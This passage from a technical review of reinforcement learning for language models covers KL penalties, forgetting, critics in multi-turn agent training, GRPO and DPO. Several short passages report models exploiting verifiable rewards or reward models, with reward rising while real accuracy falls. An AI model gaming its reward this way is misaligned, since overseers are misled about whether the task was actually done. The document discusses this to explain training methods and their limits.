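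In late 2025, *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models, described leaving out the penalty as common practice. Its developers found that this allowed freer updates without destabilizing training or causing over-optimization. They trained on about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Because this mixture is so broad, the reward itself protects many abilities that a mathematics-only reward would ignore.

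Leaving out the penalty also saves memory, because the penalty requires a frozen copy of the starting model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that copy takes up about 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the frozen copy because it didn't fit alongside the policy on the two GPUs available.

Automatic checks don't remove the risk entirely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models exploited verifiable rewards when the penalty was weak. *ARMOR* addresses a late stage of training in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems collapses.

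### How close training stays without a penalty

Dropping the penalty might do little harm if reinforcement learning tends to stay near the starting model anyway. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and looked for the best trade-off between new and old skills.

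As the language models improved at the new task with GRPO, their scores on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more of their old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights were much poorer predictors.

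Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training responses come from. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which are already fairly likely under that model, while supervised examples can come from anywhere. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO, so penalties for wrong answers weren't the cause. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

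They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients with a reward of 0 or 1 converge to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. Suppose B and C in the earlier example both earn 1. The closest correct policy keeps their original ratio of 3 to 1, giving B 75% and C 25%. This policy is 0.92 nats from the starting model, while supervised training on examples that always use C leads to a policy 2.3 nats away.

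Ordinary policy gradients don't follow this theorem exactly. If each response has its own logit and the steps are very small, the more likely of the two correct answers gains probability faster. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, B has about 95% of the probability and C only 4%, although the policy is just 1.0 nats from the starting model. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point and keep its other skills while losing much of its variety, which fits the entropy collapse that Cui and colleagues observed.

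Other work supports part of this explanation. In a small test, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from 44.8% to 47.2% with almost no forgetting. But two other training methods moved the model nearly the same distance from its starting point and retained 83% and 95% of earlier performance, so distance alone didn't determine how much the model forgot. The study measured distance with a metric other than KL divergence.

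### Forgetting over several tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting in a harder test. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, they trained image-and-text models on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the starting models did poorly, to reduce the chance that pretraining had already covered them.

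The table shows average accuracies in percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. The last column covers 11 other benchmarks, on which the model averaged 59.5% before training:

| Method | Each task, just after training on it | All five tasks, at the end | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
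| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, as Shenfeld and colleagues had found, but it lost 11 to 14 points on the five tasks and 6 to 9 on the other benchmarks. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because a model learning five unfamiliar skills probably moves further from its starting point than one improving at a single skill. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tested only models of moderate size.

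The KL penalty reduced forgetting in this model, but across three model sizes it consistently slowed learning and didn't reliably raise final accuracy. Luo and colleagues explain that the penalty compares the trained policy with the starting model only on prompts from the current task. A model training on financial charts can therefore stay close to its old behaviour on those charts while its answers to medical questions change.

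They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. For 1,000-token responses and rewards between 0 and 1, D has to stay below 0.00002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1. A small divergence on the new task guarantees nothing unless the two tasks are similar.

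CPO (continual policy optimization) needs no data from old tasks. It finds the parameters that changed most during earlier tasks and penalizes further changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters hardly helped, with a final accuracy of 56.2%, so the choice of parameters matters.

VPT's penalty may have worked better because the agent needed its old skills in the game it was training on. A language model that trains only on mathematics doesn't get this protection for its medical knowledge, even with the usual KL penalty. Developers can include other tasks in the training mixture, as Olmo 3's developers did, or test the model's other abilities separately during training.

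## Do tool use and conversation bring PPO's original conditions back?

Tool use and conversation partly bring back PPO's original conditions. When a language model runs code, searches the web or talks with a user, some of the next state comes from outside the model, and each attempt takes longer and costs more. As it did in robotics, a critic often helps in these settings, especially when each batch contains few attempts. With large batches, methods without a critic have performed as well as those with one.

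### Actions and observations

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write one turn of such a task as

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ),  oₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | hₜ, aₜ)

where hₜ is everything written so far, aₜ is the model's text in this turn, and oₜ₊₁ is the observation that comes back. The policy π belongs to the model, but P belongs to the environment.

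Suppose an agent has to repair a script that prints the total price of an order:

| Text | Source | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | prompt | no |
| Reasoning, then a command to run the script | model | yes |
| Error message about a missing package | terminal | no |
| Command to install the package | model | yes |
| Confirmation, or a time-out if the network is slow | terminal | no |
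| Corrected formula, then a command to run the script again | model | yes |
| The new total | terminal | no |

Hidden tests then check the files and assign the reward. Every token the model writes is an action. The terminal's tokens stay in the context, but the trainer masks them (leaves them out of the loss) because the policy gradient contains no terms for the environment's responses. Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to write error messages.

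Masking requires an exact record of which tokens the model sampled. Many agent programs store each turn as text and retokenize the whole history before the next turn, which can split the same words into different tokens. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training a terminal agent on the original token IDs. Together with Routing Replay, this reduced the average log-probability gap between the generation and training software from 0.021 to 0.013.

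### The four differences again

Pretraining still gives an agent a strong start, but it helps less on unfamiliar tasks. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained agents on the simulated shopping site WebShop and on two grid puzzles, Sokoban and Frozen Lake. Larger models did much better on WebShop but only slightly better on the puzzles, which have little in common with pretraining text. Without training on the puzzles, GPT-4o solved only 28% of the Sokoban ones and 27% of the Frozen Lake ones. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), unfamiliar tool outputs also make malformed turns more likely, which can destabilize training.

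The vocabulary is the same as before, so an entropy bonus can still favour useless tokens.

When the model acts in an environment, transitions can be random. In Frozen Lake, each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and slips sideways otherwise, so a four-move plan goes exactly as intended about 1% of the time. Terminals are much more predictable, but not completely. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) reports that packages often installed faster on a commercial service than on the team's own machines, which led to fewer time-outs. This randomness makes the environment's share of the variance in returns positive again, whereas it is zero in plain text generation. In Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes onto targets, nothing is random, but the model still has to wait for the environment to return the next state.

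Entropy can also jump partway through an attempt. The next step is usually obvious after a message that all tests passed, but an unexpected "permission denied" leaves several reasonable options. A model's low average entropy on ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of its uncertainty in these situations.

### What no longer works as before

An agent that wrote all its commands in advance couldn't react to a missing package. An attempt with tool use is therefore not equivalent to a single action, although a plain response is. Critic-free methods can still use the reward for the whole attempt, but that reward now depends partly on chance in the environment.

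Restarting from a prefix becomes harder too. Feeding the stored text back to the model doesn't restore the files, running programs or web pages. The trainer has to save a copy of the whole machine or repeat the commands, and repeating them may produce different outputs. A conversation with a real person can't be restarted from an earlier point.

*FOCUS* (2026) therefore restarts only from the points where sampling continuations is expected to reduce the critic's error most, and trains the critic on the results. With the same generation budget per step, it outperformed GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, web research and finding relevant code. On the web research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 55.4%, 7.2 points more than with the best alternative.

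Group comparisons work less well because attempts at the same task soon face different situations. Suppose four attempts at the repair task begin with identical commands. The installation succeeds in two, which then pass the tests, and times out in the other two, which fail. The group's average reward is 0.5, so every command after a time-out gets an advantage of −0.5, even a sensible search for another download source. With λ = 1, a critic that predicts a 10% chance of success after a time-out would give these commands an advantage of only −0.1.

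One critic-free remedy is to compare only steps taken from the same state. *TRCA* (2026) describes two such methods. GiGPO groups steps from states that recur across attempts, and GraphGPO merges attempts into a graph of states. These methods suit a small grid, but two terminal sessions rarely reach exactly the same state after the first few commands.

### Collapse in RAGEN

Besides WebShop and the puzzles, Wang and colleagues used a one-turn gambling task called Bandit. One option always gives a reward of 0.15. The other gives 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it is riskier but better on average. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Bandit and the puzzles, and a 3-billion-parameter one on WebShop. Each batch had 16 attempts at each of eight starting situations.

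On Bandit and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, though PPO collapsed later and scored higher. The agents began with varied reasoning but ended up repeating nearly identical phrases, a pattern called the "Echo Trap". An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 didn't prevent it. The spread of rewards often shrank well before performance fell. In PPO's Frozen Lake run, for example, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

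Neither random transitions nor multiple turns can explain all of these failures, since Sokoban is deterministic and Bandit has only one turn. The small models may also have been unusually fragile.

Frozen Lake is the most informative case, because GRPO was more stable there than PPO. A critic should help most when luck affects the outcome, but only if it can learn accurate values. Wang and colleagues suggest that random slips made those values too difficult to learn, because similar-looking positions led to very different results. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that value estimates are badly biased on long tasks with sparse rewards.

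PPO was more stable when trained only on the starting situations with the most varied rewards, and keeping the top half of them prevented its collapse on Frozen Lake. However, a model given supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions found by a search program solved 74.6% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 20.3% for one trained with the stabilized reinforcement learning. Much of the difficulty was probably finding good solutions by sampling.

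The original reason for reusing data in PPO applies more strongly to agents, because each attempt takes so much time and compute. But in RAGEN, agents learned faster and generalized better when each batch was used for one update instead of five or ten.

### Treating a turn as an action

The turn is a natural middle level between single tokens and whole attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that a token-level critic has trouble at turn boundaries, where the state grows by a block of outside text instead of one token. Their version of PPO treats everything the model writes in a turn as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, just before the model starts writing, and clipping applies to the whole turn.

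Treating each turn as a step also makes it practical to set λ below 1. At λ = 0.95, a one-step difference nine turns later keeps 63% of its weight in the first turn's advantage. If those turns contain 3,000 tokens and each token is a step, the weight is about 10⁻⁶⁷. Li and colleagues settled on λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 for turns, but had to keep both at 1 for tokens.

The table shows average rewards, which have different scales on the two tasks:

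| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, dropping the reference penalty or using more varied prompts didn't prevent the collapse on WebShop with reasoning. This is good evidence for using a critic on these tasks. The evidence for using turns rather than tokens is weaker, because the turn-level version also changed the clipping and the values of λ and γ, and its gains on WebShop were small.

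If the environment scores individual turns, PPO can use those scores directly. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), each score counts as the reward for the last token of its turn.

### T1, a terminal agent trained with PPO

T1 is the largest test discussed here of PPO's critic on agents. Yang and colleagues started from a Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on 15,000 synthetic terminal tasks, some of which took more than 300 tool calls. Complete successes were rare at first, so they set the reward to the number of automatic checks passed, divided by 20.

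| Setting | MuJoCo robots (2017) | T1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | untrained | fine-tuned language model |
| Starting critic | untrained | trained in an earlier run |
| Policy's learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 1 |
| λ | 0.95 | 1 |

The critic was a second network the same size as the policy, with a learning rate 15 times the policy's. At λ = 1 it served only as a baseline. Each batch contained one attempt at each of 512 tasks, so there was no group of attempts at the same task to average over. The system launched 560 attempts and kept the first 512 to finish, which saved time but discarded some of the longest tasks.

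T1 solved 64.0% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% after supervised fine-tuning. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several checkpoints tested on the same benchmark. From step 20 to step 60, scores stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%. The success rate also rose on a harder set of 100 tasks, from 28.3% to 38.0%.

Critic warm-up, which also helps in single-response reasoning, made the critic much more accurate. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when the prediction errors vary more than R does. In an earlier run without warm-up, explained variance started at −33.6. With warm-up, it was never negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

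High explained variance doesn't show that the critic can tell good commands from bad ones. The number of checks varies greatly between tasks, so a critic could explain much of the variance just by recognizing which tasks offer large rewards. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, a more accurate critic didn't raise the policy's reward. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also cautions that explained variance depends on the attempts each policy produces, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable.

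Yang and colleagues chose PPO after a short trial of GRPO with the same tasks and reward. GRPO solved 51.7% of the benchmark at both step 10 and step 20, while the final PPO run had reached 56.2% by step 10. The gap is four tasks, too few to settle which algorithm is better. Their practical argument for PPO is stronger. GRPO can't score a group of attempts at the same task until the slowest one finishes, and the repeated attempts leave room for fewer different tasks in a batch.

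### Agents trained without a critic

Critic-free training also produces capable terminal agents. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPPO, using a group of 32 attempts at each of eight tasks per batch and a reward based only on the final outcome. Its score rose from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 49.4% to 65.6% on the easier Terminal-Bench Lite. About 40% of groups contained no success and provided no training signal, so the system kept sampling until it had a full batch of useful groups. T1's higher scores don't show that PPO is better, because the two projects used different models, tasks and rewards.

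Zhu and colleagues examined what agents learn from GRPO training. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model the same situations before and after training, in Frozen Lake and a programming task. The trained model chose the better next action in fewer than half of them, but in about two-thirds when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. From these error states, it solved 51.3% of Frozen Lake tasks, compared with 38.6% before training. Much of the benefit therefore came from recovering after something went wrong. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the model was allowed few turns. Under such limits on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, PPO and GiGPO did no better than GRPO.

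### When the critic pays for itself

The fairest comparison comes from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), who changed only the advantage estimator in the policy's objective in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks with up to 64 turns. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at 128 and 512 attempts per batch. At 2,048, the two were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO needed 18–29% less computation. The critic was the better choice when compute was limited, because PPO at 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO at 512 with 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

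Wei and colleagues explain this by how closely an update's direction matches the true policy gradient. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that remains with unlimited data. A critic can lower ν, but if its predictions replace part of the return, its errors also lower c. Larger batches reduce only the effect of ν, so they favour the unbiased method.

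In experiments on simulated robots, the measured ν for GRPO on the half-cheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. At c = 1 and a batch of 1,024, the similarity would fall from 0.94 to 0.45. Longer tasks therefore need larger batches before a critic stops helping. With 200 actions per episode, PPO at λ close to 1 still led on the half-cheetah even with 65,536 attempts per batch.

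The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critic's input included the hidden tests and the target state, which the agent couldn't see, so a critic without them might help less. A separate critic also takes up memory. *SAPO* (2026) tries to avoid this by having the policy network predict the values.

A critic may be most useful in conversations with real people, because nobody can have the same conversation 16 times without remembering the earlier ones. These experiments used terminals, games and simulated websites, so they don't show how well a critic would predict the course of a conversation.

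## Is preference fine-tuning reinforcement learning in the full sense?

Preference fine-tuning with PPO is reinforcement learning by the standard textbook definition, because the model generates responses and learns from their scores. But it lacks features that many people associate with reinforcement learning, especially an environment that responds to the agent's actions and a reward that measures the real goal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective with a supervised method, training on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses.

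### Six criteria

In the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, a learner must discover which actions earn the most reward by trying them. Its main features are trial-and-error search and delayed reward. In harder problems, actions also change the situations that follow, but the definition doesn't require this. It therefore includes bandit problems, and treating a whole response as one action doesn't exclude text generation.

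Critics often have a stricter standard in mind. The table separates six criteria and applies them to four kinds of training:

| Criterion | PPO on Atari | PPO with a reward model | GRPO with verifiable rewards | DPO on fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential decisions | yes | yes, but equivalent to one large choice | yes, but equivalent to one large choice | compares whole responses |
| Environment that responds | yes | no | only with tools | no |
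| Exploration | by sampling | by sampling, near the starting model | by sampling, near the starting model | none |
| Delayed credit | yes | yes | yes, but every token gets equal credit | not addressed |
| Reward is the real goal | yes, the game score | no, a model of people's preferences | closer, but only what the check covers | no, people's past choices |
| Learns from its own samples | yes | yes | yes | no |

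Exploration in preference fine-tuning is limited because the reward model is usually frozen. Trying an unusual response can reveal what the reward model scores highly, but nothing new about what people like. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind algorithm that removes this limit by updating both the reward model and the language model as people's choices arrive. As a result, it needs far less preference data.

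### Karpathy's objection to the reward

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in August 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely counts as reinforcement learning. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, he imagined applying it to AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players. People would look at about 100,000 pairs of board positions and choose the one they liked better in each. These choices would train a reward model to imitate their "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the model scored highly. Karpathy expected this to work much worse than the real AlphaGo, which learned from winning and losing.

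He objected that the reward model measures what looks good to people instead of whether a problem has been solved, and that a policy soon learns to exploit it, so training can't continue for long. A better reward is hard to find for many everyday tasks. His examples, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, include summarizing an article, telling a joke and answering a vague question about installing software.

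These are good reasons to expect less from preference fine-tuning, but they don't make it a different kind of learning. A policy that exploits a reward model is maximizing its reward successfully. An Atari agent that found a bug worth unlimited points would be doing the same, and it would still be doing reinforcement learning. The comparison with Go, where people's opinions don't affect who wins, is also weaker for tasks like writing jokes, because opinions largely determine whether a joke is funny.

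By December 2025, training on verifiable rewards had removed part of the objection. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) called this training the new major stage of language model development and said that models had developed problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning. It described the rewards as "objective (non-gameable)" and said this allows much longer training than RLHF does. "Non-gameable" is too strong, since models have also exploited automatic checks. But a check of the final answer usually stays informative for longer during training than a model of people's preferences.

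### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

Better rewards don't answer a second objection, which concerns the structure of the training. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO on text is a form of supervised fine-tuning. They start from its objective for a group of G responses to one prompt:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢₜ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢₜ ) − β KLᵢₜ } ]

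Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and KLᵢₜ is the reference penalty for token t. They simplify the objective in four steps:

1. They drop the reference penalty, on the grounds that it has little effect and that clipping already keeps the policy close to the old one.
2. They assume that every ratio is within the clipping range, so the minimum becomes ρᵢₜ Âᵢₜ.
3. All tokens in a response have the same advantage, so they move it outside the sum over tokens.
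4. The reward is 0 or 1, so all correct responses in a group share one advantage, A⁺, and all wrong ones share another, A⁻.

The result is

J = E[ (1/G) ( A⁺ Σ_correct (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ + A⁻ Σ_wrong (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ ) ]

The gradient of each ratio is ρᵢₜ ∇ log π, and on the first update every ratio is 1. The first sum then gives the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, weighted by A⁺. The second sum lowers the probability of wrong responses, because A⁻ is negative.

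The first step is the weakest, because clipping doesn't limit total drift from the starting model. The second step removes PPO's protection against large updates and is exact only for the first update on each batch.

Samineni and colleagues call the simplified method filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model answers a batch of problems, a checker sorts the answers, and the trainer makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, with equal weights. The updated model then answers the next batch. They compared several versions with GRPO on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on Countdown, the number puzzle. The figures are accuracies in percent for two Qwen2.5 models:

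| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

Using both kinds of answer came close to GRPO in three of the four columns. On Countdown with the larger model, it was 5.5 points behind, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce with about 1,000 test problems. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, this method, GRPO and PPO all scored between 91.5% and 92.1%.

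The filtered method and GRPO often perform similarly, but they aren't interchangeable. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K with the filtered method solved 49.4% of MATH 500, a different set of problems, compared with only 34.0% when trained with GRPO.

### What is left of "supervised"

The filtered method is itself a policy gradient. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones trains only on correct answers. Subtracting a baseline of 1 changes the two weights to 0 and −1, which trains only on wrong answers. The other versions correspond to baselines in between:

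| Method | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers only | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both, with equal weights | 1 | −1 | 0.5, with the result doubled |
| GRPO, 2 of 8 answers correct | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.25, with the result divided by 0.43 |
| GRPO, 6 of 8 answers correct | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.75, with the result divided by 0.43 |

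A baseline doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. For any one prompt, with fresh samples and ignoring the division by response length, the versions in all five rows therefore push the policy in the same direction on average. They differ in how noisy the updates are and how much each prompt counts. The shared direction helps explain why every version worked on GSM8K, but the versions can still give very different results when noise matters, as they did on Countdown.

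Wrong answers are hard to describe as supervision because they show the learner what to avoid without showing it what to write, as a supervised example would. *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM article about the pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning on this basis, since its feedback is a reward or penalty rather than an instruction about the right action.

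Training only on correct answers resembles ordinary fine-tuning more closely, but the answers still come from the learner. *Chapter 2*, a set of notes on bandit problems, distinguishes evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken, from instructive feedback, which is independent of it. A teacher's solution is instructive because it is the same whatever the model would have written. In filtered fine-tuning, the model has to find a correct answer before it can learn from one, and every update changes which answers it is likely to find. Samineni and colleagues themselves attribute the training's value to this exploration and filtering.

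The derivation also applies outside language models, because it doesn't depend on the next state being the old text plus the new token. The environment's probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, so a robot that gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing could learn from the same formula, with equal credit for every motor command. If the result disqualified GRPO as reinforcement learning in the full sense, it would also disqualify REINFORCE on a robot.

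The remaining criticism, about credit assignment, is fair. GRPO penalizes the correct steps in a wrong answer as much as the mistake, a problem VinePPO avoids. GRPO also divides the penalty by the answer's length, and Samineni and colleagues found that this weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000. In their Countdown runs, wrong answers eventually grew much longer with GRPO and with the filtered method that used both correct and wrong answers, but not when training used only correct ones. They warn against treating longer responses as a sign of better reasoning. However, a trainer can remove the division by length from GRPO's formula without changing anything else about the problem.

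### The missing world

A third objection is that the model never acts on anything. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human feedback usually judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They call it "prejudgement" when an expert reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good, and "grounded" feedback when someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes. People can give grounded feedback as long as they report what happened to them.

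Prejudgement limits what an agent can discover, because a better strategy earns no reward if the judges don't recognize it. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Judges who preferred familiar moves might have trained it to avoid those strategies.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in separate short conversations. They say that RLHF bypassed much of the core of reinforcement learning, with human judgements replacing value estimates, knowledge from human text reducing the need for exploration, and reasoning in human terms reducing the need for world models. The point about value estimates is only partly right, since InstructGPT's PPO run did train a critic, which estimates value. The point about exploration fits the evidence in earlier sections well.

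In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton objected that language models imitate what people would say and have no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. He added that they don't predict how the world will respond to them and then learn from their errors. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics closer to planning than to learning about the physical world.

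His argument about goals applies best to pretraining. He defines the right action in reinforcement learning as the one that earns reward, and preference fine-tuning supplies a reward, though an imperfect one. His argument about the world is harder to answer, because in a single-turn task the episode ends with the response, and the model is never trained on what a user does with its advice.

By 2026, Sutton was also stressing that the weights of a deployed language model never change. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent has to keep learning wherever it finds itself. If the definition of reinforcement learning required such continual learning, it would exclude most of the field's famous successes. The robots and Atari agents trained with PPO learned in small simulated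 worlds and stopped learning when training ended. Silver and Sutton call the period of such work the "era of simulation" and count it as reinforcement learning. Lifelong learning is therefore better understood as a goal for the field than as a requirement for counting as reinforcement learning.

### Where DPO belongs

DPO reaches the objective of RLHF without sampling any responses during training. Its derivation starts from the best policy under the reference penalty, π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

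r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

RLHF usually assumes that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The unknown Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The policy can then take the place of the reward model, and training minimizes

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ] − β log [ π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ] )

for each pair in which people preferred y₁. This is a classification problem, in which the policy has to identify the preferred response.

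As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, the loss doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses, and nothing guarantees that a lower loss means a higher expected reward. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response, the rejected one and all others these probabilities:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All others | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
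| Reference model | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.626 |
| Policy 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0.626 |

Both trained policies have the same loss because each makes the preferred response four times as likely as the rejected one. But the second policy gives the preferred response less often than the reference model did. Most of the second policy's probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. A method that samples from the policy being trained would generate those responses and score them.

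Some researchers nevertheless classify DPO as reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026) calls it "a widely used offline RL method" and uses it to train research agents. A fine-tuned model first attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form four training pairs. Offline reinforcement learning is an established branch that learns from stored experience, so the label is reasonable when the data record what an agent did and how well it worked. It fits less well when people have compared texts from other models. In both cases the objective comes from reinforcement learning, but the learner can't try new actions during training.

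### Why online training often does better

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF produce the same model if they have the same objective and data. The proof assumes perfect optimization, policies flexible enough to reach the optimum, and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policies.

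Suppose people prefer response B to response A 73% of the time. A reward model fits this by scoring B higher than A by 1, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the optimal policy produces B about 2.7 (e) times as often as A. DPO fits the same ratio directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Sampling more responses and scoring them with this reward model adds no information about people's preferences, because all of the reward model's information about them came from the original comparisons.

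In practice, online training did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both methods, so only the training data differed. The offline version used the original human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on those comparisons, and paired the best with the worst. With the same starting model and number of gradient steps, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether training used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. A round of online training also improved a model that had already completed DPO.

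They tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Both versions used the same form of reference penalty, so a weaker penalty offline can't account for the whole gap. Nearly tripling the amount of online data hardly helped, which is evidence against extra samples merely making optimization easier. Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from one narrow source, so the improvement didn't require more varied data for the reward model.

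Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Similarly, a reader can check whether a poem rhymes by comparing the ends of the lines, but a poet has to plan each line to reach the rhyme. A reward model can learn the simple rule for judging from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that satisfies it. DPO has to learn to write summaries directly. It still faces the sequential problem, because its score for each token implicitly depends on everything that could follow, much as a Q function does. Consistent with this explanation, reward models that scored whole summaries predicted preferences on new data better than models that added up per-token scores.

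If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training gained only about one percentage point over DPO. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order. A reward model for ROUGE-L would have to memorize the references, and a policy that had memorized them could copy them.

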